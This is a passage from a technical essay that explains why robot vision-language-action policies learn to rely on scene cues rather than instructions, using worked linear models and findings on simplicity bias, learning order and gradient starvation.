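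In one experiment, five short features were each right 60% of the time and one longer feature was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the reliable feature once it had ten or more bits. This looks like Shah and colleagues' result, except that when the unreliable features were at their simplest, with two bits each, the networks failed only once the reliable feature had 14 or more bits. A preference for simplicity alone would not lead us to expect the simplest unreliable features to do the least harm.

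In another experiment, the networks could use either an eight-bit feature that was right 85% of the time or a second feature of six to twelve bits. With 80,000 or more training examples, both kinds of network learned to use the more reliable feature, so networks don't always use the simpler feature when it predicts worse.

Some of the transformers' failures were also due to too little training. On an 18-bit parity with 80,000 examples, a transformer trained for 10,000 steps stayed at chance even on its training data, but with 100,000 steps it reached 100% accuracy on new data. The comparison between architectures is also loosely controlled, because at the same width setting the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP and used a different learning rate.

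Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, provide the sharpest contrast with Shah and colleagues. They trained small networks on a complex feature that always gave the right answer and a simpler one that agreed with it most of the time. The simpler feature slowed learning of the complex one, often considerably. But even when the two agreed in 99% of the examples, the networks eventually learned the complex feature perfectly. This probably differs from Shah and colleagues' result largely because the networks received fresh examples throughout training, so they couldn't fit the exceptions by memorising them.

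In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings of bits with random errors and tested them on clean strings. They measured a function's simplicity by its sensitivity, which is the sum, over all input bits, of the probability that flipping that bit changes the answer. Simpler functions have lower sensitivity. In cases constructed so that a wrong function fitted the noisy data about as well as the true one, transformers could get stuck on the wrong function. A bias toward low sensitivity doesn't fully explain the failures, however, because an older kind of recurrent network that lacks this bias also learned poorly from noisy strings.

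### A worked example with plus and minus ones

Suppose there is a cup and a can on a counter, one on the left and one on the right. Let the goal input *g* be +1 for "pick up the cup" and −1 for "pick up the can". Let the layout *p* be +1 if the cup is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The action *a* is +1 for reaching left and −1 for reaching right. The correct action is then

a = g · p

If we ask for the can (g = −1) and the cup is on the left (p = +1), the product is −1, so the robot should reach right. The correct direction depends on the product of the instruction and the layout, so neither is enough by itself. Mathematicians call this an interaction of order two.

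Now suppose the training data come from four kitchens, each with its own wallpaper, one fixed layout and one instruction.

| Kitchen | Instruction *g* | Layout *p* | Correct action *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 (cup) | +1 (cup on the left) | +1 (left) |
| 2 | −1 (can) | +1 (cup on the left) | −1 (right) |
| 3 | +1 (cup) | −1 (cup on the right) | −1 (right) |
| 4 | −1 (can) | −1 (cup on the right) | +1 (left) |

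A robot that recognises the wallpaper can look up the action without multiplying anything. If k₁ is 1 in kitchen 1 and 0 elsewhere, and k₂, k₃ and k₄ are defined the same way, then the action is a = k₁ − k₂ − k₃ + k₄. This is a sum of single inputs, an interaction of order one, so the scene route is simpler here than the goal route. The instruction alone would not work, since "pick up the cup" means left in kitchen 1 and right in kitchen 3. A robot that uses the scene route reaches left in kitchen 1 and picks up the cup even when we ask for the can.

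The RoboCasa kitchens appear to be a real example of this. *LangForce* attributes the vision-only network's success there to training and test scenes so similar that the image almost determines the action.

The picture changes if the layout varies. Take one kitchen where people always ask for the cup and another where they always ask for the can, and let the cup and can swap sides at random between episodes. The wallpaper is now a scene cue *c*, equal to +1 in the cup kitchen and −1 in the can kitchen. It still reveals the goal perfectly, because c = g in every training example. But knowing the kitchen no longer tells the robot which way to reach. It has to compute

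a = c · p

This is the same kind of product as g · p, so the scene route is no longer simpler. A lookup from one input needs one linear piece, depends on one direction of the input and has a sensitivity of 1, while either product scores 2 on all three measures. Description length depends on what the network has already learned, but we have no general reason to think that c · p takes fewer bits than g · p.

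In both examples, the scene and the instruction always indicate the same goal, so the data don't determine what effect the goal input has. The simplicity view predicts that the network will read the goal from the scene when the layouts are fixed. When the layouts vary, it predicts no preference for either source unless the wallpaper is easier for the network to read than the instruction.

### Why products take longer to learn

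Research on how networks learn such functions helps show how large a lookup's advantage is. When the layout varies evenly, a · g and a · p both average zero over the training data, so neither input alone is informative about the action at the start of training. With a lookup, the wallpaper correlates with the action from the first step.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) makes this precise with a quantity called the leap. If we write the target function as a sum of products of inputs, and order the products so that each adds as few new inputs as possible, the leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ has a leap of one because each term adds one input, while z₁z₂z₃ has a leap of three because the network has to find all three inputs together. This work builds on *The merged-staircase property*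 (2022), which identified functions with a leap of one as the ones such networks can learn quickly.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function with leap *k* takes about d^max(k−1, 1) training steps to learn, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a leap of one or two takes roughly a thousand steps, a leap of three a million and a leap of four a billion. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks and a particular class of functions, with some changes to the usual training method.

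So the product of two inputs is harder to learn than a single input, but perhaps not by much. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proves that ordinary training of a two-layer network can learn a product of two inputs from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than *d*. If the goal route were just g · p, its higher order alone would let the network learn the scene route only slightly sooner. But the network has to work out the layout, *p*, from thousands of pixels in a camera image, and this may involve interactions of much higher order. These theorems also assume independent inputs, whereas the problem here exists because the scene and the goal are correlated.

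There is some evidence that larger models learn in the same order. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) found that transformers trained on natural language first learn interactions among a few words and later those among many.

Uneven layouts make shortcuts easier to find. Suppose the cup is on the left in 70% of the episodes, whatever the instruction. The average of *p* is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and so are the averages of a · g and a · c. The network can now reduce its error using only the instruction or only the wallpaper, by going to the usual place of the object it indicates. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) similarly argues that a network may pass a test of a complex rule through simpler steps that the task happens to expose, without learning the full interaction.

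### The instruction may be simpler still

The same examples raise the main objection to the simplicity view, which is that an instruction is far simpler than an image. LIBERO-Goal has only ten instructions, each worded the same way every time, while the images change with every movement of the arm. If each instruction always calls for the same motion in training, the simplest function may be a lookup from the instruction, a = g. If ignoring the language input makes a policy simpler, as Xu and colleagues argue, ignoring the images should too. Zhang and colleagues and *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) both found policies that rely on such a lookup.

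For tasks that need careful visual guidance, reading the target from the scene may add little complexity, because the network has to extract visual features anyway. A robot reaching for a cup, for example, must see how close its gripper is to the cup. But this argument makes simplicity depend on what the network has already learned, which can also favour the goal route. Marty and colleagues point out that pretraining can lower the description length of a complex function. A pretrained vision-language model can often already find a named object, so the goal route may be simple for that part of a VLA. Xu and colleagues focus on the part that produces the actions, which usually starts from random weights and lacks this knowledge.

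The simplicity view therefore predicts that the network will read the goal from the scene only if the scene alone nearly determines the action and the instruction alone does not. The four kitchens meet this condition because the same instruction requires different actions in different kitchens. If each kitchen and each instruction had just one action, a lookup from either would fit the data, and both lookups would be of order one. Anyone using the simplicity view would then have to explain why one lookup is simpler for the network than the other.

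Counting pieces or interactions doesn't explain this in LIBERO-Object, where each instruction has its own arrangement of objects. It also doesn't explain why π0.5 followed the new instruction in the soup scene but almost never in the salad dressing scene. Both tasks require the same kind of function, so any difference in simplicity must come from the particular objects and arrangements, or from how easily the network extracts them.

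*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, suggests that the apparent bias towards simplicity may be a bias towards patterns that occur disproportionately often in the data. Simplicity and frequency are hard to separate in robot data, because a background that identifies the task may also be visible in thousands of frames.

The description length that Marty and colleagues use could in principle show which lookup is simpler for a given network, because they measure it by training that network on one feature at a time and adding up the extra errors it makes before it has learned the feature. A simple function is then by definition one that the network learns from few examples. By this measure, the claim that networks prefer simple functions is very close to the claim that they prefer whatever they learn fastest.

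## The learning-order view: scene features are learned sooner

How quickly a network learns a feature depends on more than the feature's complexity. Even when two features enter a function in the same way, the network can learn one faster because it is stronger in the input. On the learning-order view, the scene signals the task more strongly than the instruction does, so the network learns to act on the scene first.

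### A large cue and a small one

Let the scene cue *c* and the goal input *g* both be +1 for the drawer task and −1 for the cup task, as in the earlier two-weight model, but let the scene feature reach the network at twice the size. The output is then

a = w_scene · 2c + w_goal · g

In training, *c* and *g* both always equal the correct action, +1 or −1, so the squared error is e², where e = 1 − 2w_scene − w_goal. Each step of gradient descent changes w_scene in proportion to 2e and w_goal in proportion to e. If both weights start at zero, w_scene therefore stays twice as large as w_goal. Training ends when the error reaches zero, which requires 2 × 2w_goal + w_goal = 1. This gives w_goal = 0.2 and w_scene = 0.4, so the scene feature supplies 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the output and the goal input supplies 0.2.

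If the robot is in the drawer kitchen and is asked for the cup, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, which favours the drawer.

If the scene feature has size *s* instead of 2, w_scene stays *s* times as large as w_goal, and the error reaches zero when s² · w_goal + w_goal = 1. The scene's share of the output is then

s² / (1 + s²)

Size counts twice, because a larger feature makes its weight grow faster and then also multiplies that weight.

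| Size of scene feature, *s* | Scene's share | Goal input's share | Output in the crossed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.80 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | +0.98 |

The two lookups in this model are equally simple, so the simplicity view doesn't predict which one the network will favour, but the learning-order view does. The network favours the scene only because we made the scene feature larger. With s = 0.5, the instruction would supply 80% of the output.

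Repeating a feature works much like enlarging it. If the wallpaper appears as *k* separate inputs of size 1, all the weights grow at the same speed and the wallpaper supplies k/(k + 1) of the output. Four copies have the same effect as doubling the size. A background that fills most of a camera image may have a similar advantage over a small object.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the correct output in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use it.

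To vary predictivity and availability independently, they generated each example from two hidden numbers, a "core" feature and a "shortcut" feature. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the correct class. They turned each number into a vector with 100 entries and added the two vectors to make the network's input. They changed availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies a feature's vector by a constant, like the factor *s* above. Nesting passes the vector through random non-linear layers, so the network has to undo more steps to recover the feature.

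Hermann and colleagues found that when both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever was more amplified. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut even when it was right less often than the core feature. In one set of runs, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and the excess grew with the number of layers. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias toward the shortcut.

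Linear models showed almost no such bias, whereas the linear model in the worked example is strongly biased, because the data differ. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features that sometimes disagree, so one way of combining them is best. A linear model can reach that combination at any amplification by putting a smaller weight on the larger feature. In the worked example, scene and goal always agree, so many combinations fit perfectly, and the feature sizes determine which one gradient descent reaches.

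Hermann and colleagues also tested images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify them. The network favoured whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape was less reliable. They then used a version of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, in which the bird indicated the correct class 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised that accuracy. Networks pretrained on a large photograph collection showed the same pattern.

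The counter in a robot's camera image covers many more pixels than the soup can on it, so a scene cue may well be more available than the object the instruction names. But these experiments compare one image feature with another, so they don't show whether an image feature is more available than a sentence.

### What a network contains before training

Availability is a useful explanation only if we can measure it without first seeing which feature the network uses. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) provide one way to do this in *What shapes feature representations?*. They used linear probes to measure how easily later layers of an image network could read each feature, before and after training the network.

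Hermann and Lampinen used images that each showed one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. Even in untrained networks, the probes could identify all three features better than chance. Colour was the easiest to identify, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on data in which two features always occurred together and either one was enough to give the right answer. The order was the same after training. In some layers, the harder feature of the pair had become even harder to identify than in the untrained network, although it predicted the answer perfectly.

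These results show what the networks represented, not necessarily what they used. Hermann and Lampinen tested use directly with 32-bit strings. The first half of each string carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. The second half carried a harder feature that required combining bits non-linearly and was right 90% of the time. Even when the easy feature was right only 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the harder one. The network had only 256 training examples, which may partly explain this result.

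For a VLA, the relevant time to measure which features are easy to learn is after pretraining and before training on robot data. The way the pretrained part represents the image and the words determines what information the untrained action part can easily use at that point.

### The kernel account of learning speed

For very wide networks, there is a formula for how fast they learn each part of a task. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. We can divide the kernel into separate patterns over the training data, known as eigenfunctions, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue. As Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain, under squared error the part of the error that follows a given pattern shrinks with training time *t* as

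exp(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue therefore takes a tenth of the time.

In the worked example with s = 2, suppose 1% of the examples are crossed and the correct action follows the goal input. For a linear network, the kernel is the dot product of the inputs, and it has two patterns, with eigenvalues of about 4.97 and 0.03. The first pattern is roughly what scene and goal have in common, and the network learns it about 156 times as fast as the second, which separates scene from goal. If the two features were the same size, the ratio would still be 99, so most of the gap comes from how rare the crossed examples are. The larger scene feature widens the gap somewhat, but its main effect is to raise the scene's contribution to the fast pattern from half to about 80%.

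Hermann and colleagues use the kernel to explain why non-linear networks are biased even when features are noisy. They show that a two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product s · m, where *s* is the feature's amplification and *m* is the distance of its class average from zero, which increases with predictivity. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features. In their set-up, m is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. By this formula, the ReLU network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature has more than about 1.24 times the amplification of the other.

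The formula gives the direction of the bias, not its size. Hermann and colleagues derive the formula by assuming little noise and replacing the kernel with a simpler approximation. The difference between the two features first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so it may be very slight for small changes in amplification.

Lim and colleagues apply the same theory to data that form clusters, such as photographs of waterbirds over water. In a linear network, directions that point towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. The network can therefore learn a feature sooner because it is common, even if it isn't larger in any single example. To see whether non-linear networks behave similarly, they mapped which pixels the fast and slow patterns depend on in a small convolutional network. The fast patterns depended mainly on the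 background in Waterbirds and on a small patch in the corner of the image in a set of handwritten digits.

They also show that common features can keep more influence after training has finished. Suppose two clusters lie in perpendicular directions, with averages of length 1, and contain 95% and 5% of the examples. If σ² is the average scatter within the clusters, the final weight on a cluster that makes up a fraction π of the data is

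π / (σ² + π)

With σ² = 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, so the common cluster has about ten times the influence of the rare one. With σ² = 0.01, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.99 and 0.83. If this carries over to robots, a few crossed demonstrations should have less effect when images of the same kitchen vary a lot. The result describes the best fit, so it holds for any linear network that reaches that fit, not only very wide ones.

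The exact formula for learning speed assumes an extremely wide network, whose kernel stays constant during training. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) warns that conclusions from wide, shallow networks don't transfer to the deep networks used in practice. The kernel account is therefore more useful as evidence that strength and frequency can set the order of learning than for predicting how long a VLA will take to learn.

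### One input stream before the other

So far, both features have entered the same layer. A goal-conditioned policy instead receives the images and the goal as separate inputs, and may process each for several layers before merging them. This separation can greatly magnify a difference in how fast the two features are learned.

Suppose the scene feature, with s = 2, and the goal input each pass through a separate two-layer linear network, and the two results are added to give the output. All weights start at 0.01. In a two-layer network, each weight grows in proportion to the weight in the other layer, so the weights grow exponentially at first, and the scene weights grow at twice the rate of the goal weights. When the scene weights have grown 70-fold, the goal weights have grown only about 8-fold. The error is then zero, with 99.3% of the output coming from the scene and 0.7% from the goal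 input. In the one-layer model, the same data gave 80% and 20%.

If a few examples are crossed, the network does eventually learn to use the goal input, but there is a period when it uses the scene almost alone. Let C_scene and C_goal be the average products of each input with the correct action. Let R_goal be the average product of the goal input with the error that remains once the network has fitted the scene. For very small starting weights, the two learning times have the ratio

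t_goal / t_scene = 1 + (C_scene − C_goal) / R_goal

This applies when C_scene is larger than C_goal. If a fraction ε of the examples is crossed, C_scene = s(1 − 2ε), C_goal = 1 and R_goal = 4ε(1 − ε). With s = 2, learning to use the goal input takes 2.7 times as long as learning to use the scene when 10% of the examples are crossed, 25 times when 1% are, and 250 times when 0.1% are. With no crossed examples, R_goal is zero and the period never ends, which the gradient starvation view explains.

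Where the streams merge also matters. If the scene feature and the goal input share the first layer, that layer learns both together, and the shares return to 80% and 20%. In deep linear networks, merging the streams at a deeper layer lengthens the period in which the network uses only one of them. VLAs typically merge the streams at an intermediate depth, because the image passes through its own encoder before a language model processes the image features and the words together.

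A network can learn the less useful stream first. With 10% crossed examples, the scene cue alone can remove 64% of the squared error, while the goal input can remove all of it. The network still learns the scene first because C_scene is 1.6 and C_goal is 1. An input's reliability affects both how fast it is learned and how useful it is, but its size affects only the speed. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes the same effect in networks that combine sensors. Starting from weights near zero, these networks first reach a plateau where they use one sensor. In a small demonstration, the sensor learned first lowered the error less than the one learned second.

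Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, tested a similar idea on larger networks. Their "greedy learner hypothesis" holds that a network with two input streams comes to rely on the one it learns from fastest and stops learning to use the other. Their networks had one branch per stream, with connections between the branches at several layers. They measured how much each branch relied on the other stream by cutting off the information it received from that stream and recording the relative loss of accuracy. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth information, but the depth branch lost only 1% without the colour information.

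They also trained networks on two copies of the same stream. Across many runs, the imbalance averaged about zero, whereas with two different streams it consistently favored one stream. Their estimate of learning speed, calculated from the size of the weight updates, had much the same distribution. This supports the hypothesis, but it shows only that how fast a network learns from a stream is correlated with how much it uses that stream.

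An experiment with handwritten digits goes further by changing how quickly the network learns from each input. Each example had a grey image and a coloured one, and the colour indicated the digit in training but was a poor guide in testing. A network trained on the grey images alone reached 99% accuracy, but one trained on both reached only 45%. When Wu and colleagues added training steps that sped up learning from whichever image was being learned more slowly, the joint network reached 91%. Some of the remaining gap arises because the network averages the outputs of its two branches, so a wrong answer from the colour branch can override a right one from the grey branch. After the added steps, the grey branch scored 99% by itself.

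*Modality Competition* (2022) studies theoretically why joint training can do worse than training on the best single stream. A network with one stream is easier to analyse because no other stream competes to explain the same labels.

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* presents evidence that early training can permanently affect how a network combines its inputs. It found these critical periods even with stereo and multi-view images, where neither stream was more informative than the other or different in kind. It concludes that networks should train on all their streams from the start, because joining separately pretrained parts later produces representations that miss information available only from the combined streams. The goal route depends on such information. If the conclusion holds for VLAs, Xu and colleagues' remedy, which trains on images alone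 first, should work poorly.

### Why the scene might be faster for robots

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues apply the idea of learning speed to VLAs. They analysed 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot demonstrations from many laboratories. They used pretrained image networks to turn the first frame of each episode into a vector, and a pretrained text network to turn each instruction into a vector. The image vectors from different datasets formed clearly separate groups. The instruction vectors also rarely overlapped between datasets, but they lay closer together, because most robots do similar things, such as picking up objects or opening drawers, and people describe these in similar words.

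Xing and colleagues argue from this that a network would learn to tell the datasets apart by their images before it learned to do so by their instructions. Features that lie further apart vary more across the data, and networks tend to learn high-variance features first. They support this with a gradient analysis of linear models in an appendix. The worked example above shows the mechanism, since a feature's share of the output depends on how far apart its two values lie. If two kitchens are four units apart and their instructions only one, then s = 4 and the scene supplies 16/17, or 94%, of the output.

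The distances were measured on real robot data, but their link to learning speed in a VLA is a hypothesis. The image and text vectors come from different networks, so their distances may not be comparable. A VLA also rescales its inputs in many layers and can learn to enlarge small differences between instructions. Pretraining may already have done this for "pick up the cup" and "pick up the can", which differ by only one word but refer to different objects.

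Another reason to expect networks to learn scene features sooner is that the instruction stays the same for a whole episode while the images and actions change. The instruction alone can therefore explain only differences between task averages. Suppose the arm's sideways motion has a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from changes during episodes and 1 from differences between task averages. A network that uses only the instruction can remove at most a quarter of the squared error. It needs visual features to reduce the rest, and nearly every step pushes it to learn them.

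This argument also comes from the form of the data, not from observing a VLA as it trains, and it doesn't cover every scene cue. The wallpaper, like the instruction, stays constant during an episode. The visual features that help predict changing actions are those that track the gripper and the objects. Early in training, the network could use these features to infer the task from the arm's motion, which reveals it within about ten steps of an episode's start in the bowl tasks of Li and colleagues. But these features don't explain why a network would learn the wallpaper before the instruction.

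Language is not always learned more slowly than the scene. Wu and colleagues point to visual question answering, where networks often ignore the picture and guess the answer from the wording of the question. The instruction shortcut in robots may be similar. Whether a policy learns to use the scene or the words first probably depends on the images and sentences in its training data, so it has to be measured for each dataset.

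Crossed tests on copies of a VLA saved throughout training would measure the order directly. If the learning-order view is right, early copies should do the scene's usual task whatever the instruction, and any response to a new instruction should appear later. Linear probes on the network before robot training could test the view separately. If the view explains why π0.5 fetched the salad dressing in the soup scene but almost never the soup in the salad dressing scene, the probes should show that the salad dressing scene is already easier to recognise.

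## The gradient starvation view: the first route removes the signal for the second

According to the gradient starvation view, a network that learns the scene route first doesn't learn the goal route because the scene route has already removed the errors it would have learned from. Once a robot has learned to open the drawer in kitchen A, it no longer makes the errors from which it would learn what "open the drawer" means. Learning order alone doesn't explain this, since the robot could still learn the meaning later.

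### The gradient is the remaining error

The effect is easiest to follow in a network that chooses between two actions, such as reaching left and reaching right. The network computes a score *u*, where a positive score favours left. Let *y* be +1 if the demonstrator reached left and −1 if not. The usual loss for such choices is the cross-entropy:

loss = log(1 + exp(−y · u))

The network assigns the demonstrated action the probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−y · u)). The derivative of the loss with respect to the score has size 1 − p, the probability the network still assigns to the wrong action. The gradient of every weight includes this factor, whichever input the weight belongs to.

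| Score in favour of the right action | Probability *p* | Size of the gradient, 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Suppose the network raises the score using only the wallpaper. Once it is 99% sure of the right action, this factor has fallen to a fiftieth of its starting value for the weights that read the instruction, and at 99.99% it has fallen to a five-thousandth. The instruction still predicts the action perfectly, but there is almost no error left to train those weights.

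The cross-entropy gradient shrinks but never quite reaches zero, so learning continues ever more slowly. In a model with a single weight, raising the probability of the correct answer to 99.99% takes about 100 times as long as raising it to 99%.

### From rare features to a general definition

The term comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a network with one hidden layer that separates two classes. Every example of the first class contains feature 1, and a fraction *r* of them also contain feature 2. The second class contains neither, so either feature is enough to identify the first class. Training stops when the network gives every example of the first class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under some assumptions about the data and the starting weights, they prove that an example with only feature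 2 then gets a probability of at most

1 / (1 + exp(−r · log((1 − δ)/δ)))

With r = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the network is 99.99% sure of the examples it trained on, but only 72% sure when it has to rely on feature 2.

Part of the gap exists because feature 2 appears in only a tenth of the examples. Starvation makes the gap much wider. At the limit in this example, the gradient for feature 2 is about 7,000 times smaller than it would be without feature 1.

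The theorem doesn't apply directly to instructions. Every episode comes with an instruction, so r = 1 and the formula gives 1 − δ, which sets no limit. The theorem fits better when a particular wording appears in only a tenth of the demonstrations of some action, while a background appears in all of them.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a network to tell the dogs from the cats. It classified altered photographs perfectly but was right on only 43.2% of unaltered ones. They conclude that it used brightness alone. But unaltered photographs also differ in brightness, so the network may have learned something about the animals' shapes that influenced its answers less than brightness did.

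Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, made the idea more general. They assume a linearised network, one so wide that its output is a linear function of its weights, as in the kernel account of learning speed. They then build a matrix with a row for each training example and a column for each weight. Each entry measures how much the weight changes the output for that example, multiplied by the correct answer, +1 or −1. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into a product U S Vᵀ, which provides their definitions:

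| Term | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Feature *j* | Row *j* of Vᵀ | A combination of weights that can change together |
| Strength *s_j* | The *j*th singular value, in S | How much that change affects the outputs over the whole training set |
| Weight in each example | Column *j* of U | How much of the feature each example contains |
| Response *z_j* | The sum over examples of output × correct answer × weight in the example | How much the network uses the feature |

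Feature *i* starves feature *j* if making *i* stronger lowers the final response to *j*, which they write as dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0.

A feature in this sense can combine several inputs. In the linear model with a scene cue of size 2 and a goal input of size 1, every row of the matrix is (2, 1) when the two always agree. The training data then contain a single feature that combines scene and goal, so neither input can starve the other under this definition. A second feature appears only when some examples are crossed. With 1% crossed, the squared strengths of the two features are in the ratio 4.97 to 0.03, the same numbers that set the learning speeds earlier. Under the definition, the strong shared feature can then starve the weak one that separates scene from goal.

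### What the theorem proves

To find the final responses, Pezeshki and colleagues follow the remaining errors instead of the weights. They give each example *i* a number α_i between 0 and 1, which at the end of training equals 1 − p for that example. They also add weight decay, a penalty of (μ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, because without it the weights would grow forever on data that the network can separate. With the α's written as a row, they change according to

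dα/dt = η [log((1 − α)/α) − (1/μ) α U S² Uᵀ]

The first term pulls each error back towards 0.5, the value for a pure guess. The second pushes the errors down as the network uses its features. If U S² Uᵀ had entries only on its diagonal, each error would change independently. The other entries arise when examples share features, so that learning from one example also lowers the error on another. At the end of training the responses are

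z* = (1/μ) S² Uᵀ α*ᵀ

The network's final response to a feature therefore depends on how much error remains in the examples that contain it. These equations reach the same end point as ordinary gradient descent, but by a different path.

Theorem 2 of the paper covers a linearised network trained with cross-entropy on two classes and two features. One group of examples contains mainly feature 1 and the other mainly feature 2, but each also has a little of the other feature. If feature 1 is stronger, then dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, so feature 1 starves feature 2. This happens because a stronger feature 1 reduces the error on the examples from which the network would otherwise have learned feature 2.

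The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which may be modest. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate it with a case that has two training examples, a coupling of 0.6 between the features, and s₂ = 2. If we set μ = 1 and solve their equations, the response to feature 2 is 0.21 when s₁ = 2 and 0.16 when s₁ = 6. Tripling the strength of feature 1 lowers the response to feature 2 by about a quarter, so a starved feature can still have considerable influence.

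### Two moons, coloured digits and blond men

In the clearest illustration in *Gradient Starvation*, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two classes of points that form interlocking crescents on a plane. When the crescents overlapped slightly, so that no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When Pezeshki and colleagues moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, with a margin of 0.1, the network used little more than the horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

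In the overlapping version, a few points can't be classified correctly from horizontal position alone, so they continue to provide a gradient for learning to use vertical position. Crossed demonstrations could similarly provide a gradient for learning to use a robot's instruction.

They also tested less artificial data, including a task of deciding whether a handwritten digit was below five. The digit's colour agreed with the label in 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, a network using only the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test images. With a penalty that keeps outputs from growing so large that the gradient vanishes, it scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

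The 23.7% by itself is weak evidence of starvation. Colour predicted the label better than shape did in training, so a classifier that combined the two perfectly would still follow colour whenever they disagreed, and would score about 10% in the test. The network's almost complete confidence when given colour without a digit is stronger evidence, because colour had been wrong in 15% of the training images.

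The other task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people in the training images were women, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the images, so gender was a useful clue to blond hair. The ordinary network classified 94.6% of test images correctly, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men. With a version of the penalty, the figure for blond men rose to 83.2%. The training images therefore contained enough information to classify most blond men correctly, but ordinary training made poor use of it.

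These networks were of ordinary width, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. The image results are also accuracies, not gradient measurements. Pezeshki and colleagues had to tune the penalty, and for the digits they used the test data to help tune it.

### Two routes with two weights each

Starvation can be far more severe in a network that isn't linearised. Suppose each route multiplies its input by two weights, one after the other. The output is

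a = 2c · p_scene + g · p_goal

where p_scene and p_goal are each the product of two weights, and *c* and *g* always equal the correct action, +1 or −1. All four weights start equal, so both products start at the same small value, p₀. The error is e = 1 − 2p_scene − p_goal.

As in the two-stream network of the previous section, each weight grows in proportion to the other weight on its route, so in relative terms the scene product always grows twice as fast as the goal product. If the goal product has grown by a factor *E* when training ends, the scene product has grown by E². Training ends when the error is zero:

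2 p₀ E² + p₀ E = 1

The first term is the scene's share of the output and the second is the goal's.

| Starting value p₀ | Growth of goal product, *E* | Scene's share | Goal input's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 93% | 7% |
| 0.0001 | 70 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.000001 | 707 | 99.93% | 0.07% |

The third row is that two-stream network, whose weights all started at 0.01. In a one-layer model with the same inputs, the goal input keeps its 20% however small the initial weights are, because the size of a weight doesn't affect how fast it grows.

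The goal route would have learned the task on its own. Without the scene, training ends when p₀E = 1, and the goal input then supplies the whole output from any positive starting value. With p₀ = 0.0001, the goal route would take a little over twice as long as the scene route to get halfway. In joint training, the error reaches zero too soon for that. Every gradient is then zero too, so further training on the same kind of data changes nothing.

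Pretraining can change the outcome by giving the goal route a head start. If the scene product starts at 0.0001 and the goal product at 0.01, each route ends up contributing exactly half the output. The pretrained part of a VLA may provide this head start, but the untrained action part does not.

### Cross-entropy, regression and flow matching

The original theory is about cross-entropy, but many VLAs are trained to predict continuous motions. Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write out the loss for flow matching, a common method. It mixes the demonstrated action x₁ with random noise x₀ to get x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, where *t* lies between 0 and 1. The network *v* receives this mixture, the observation and the instruction, and has to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

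loss = average of ‖v(x_t, t, o, g) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

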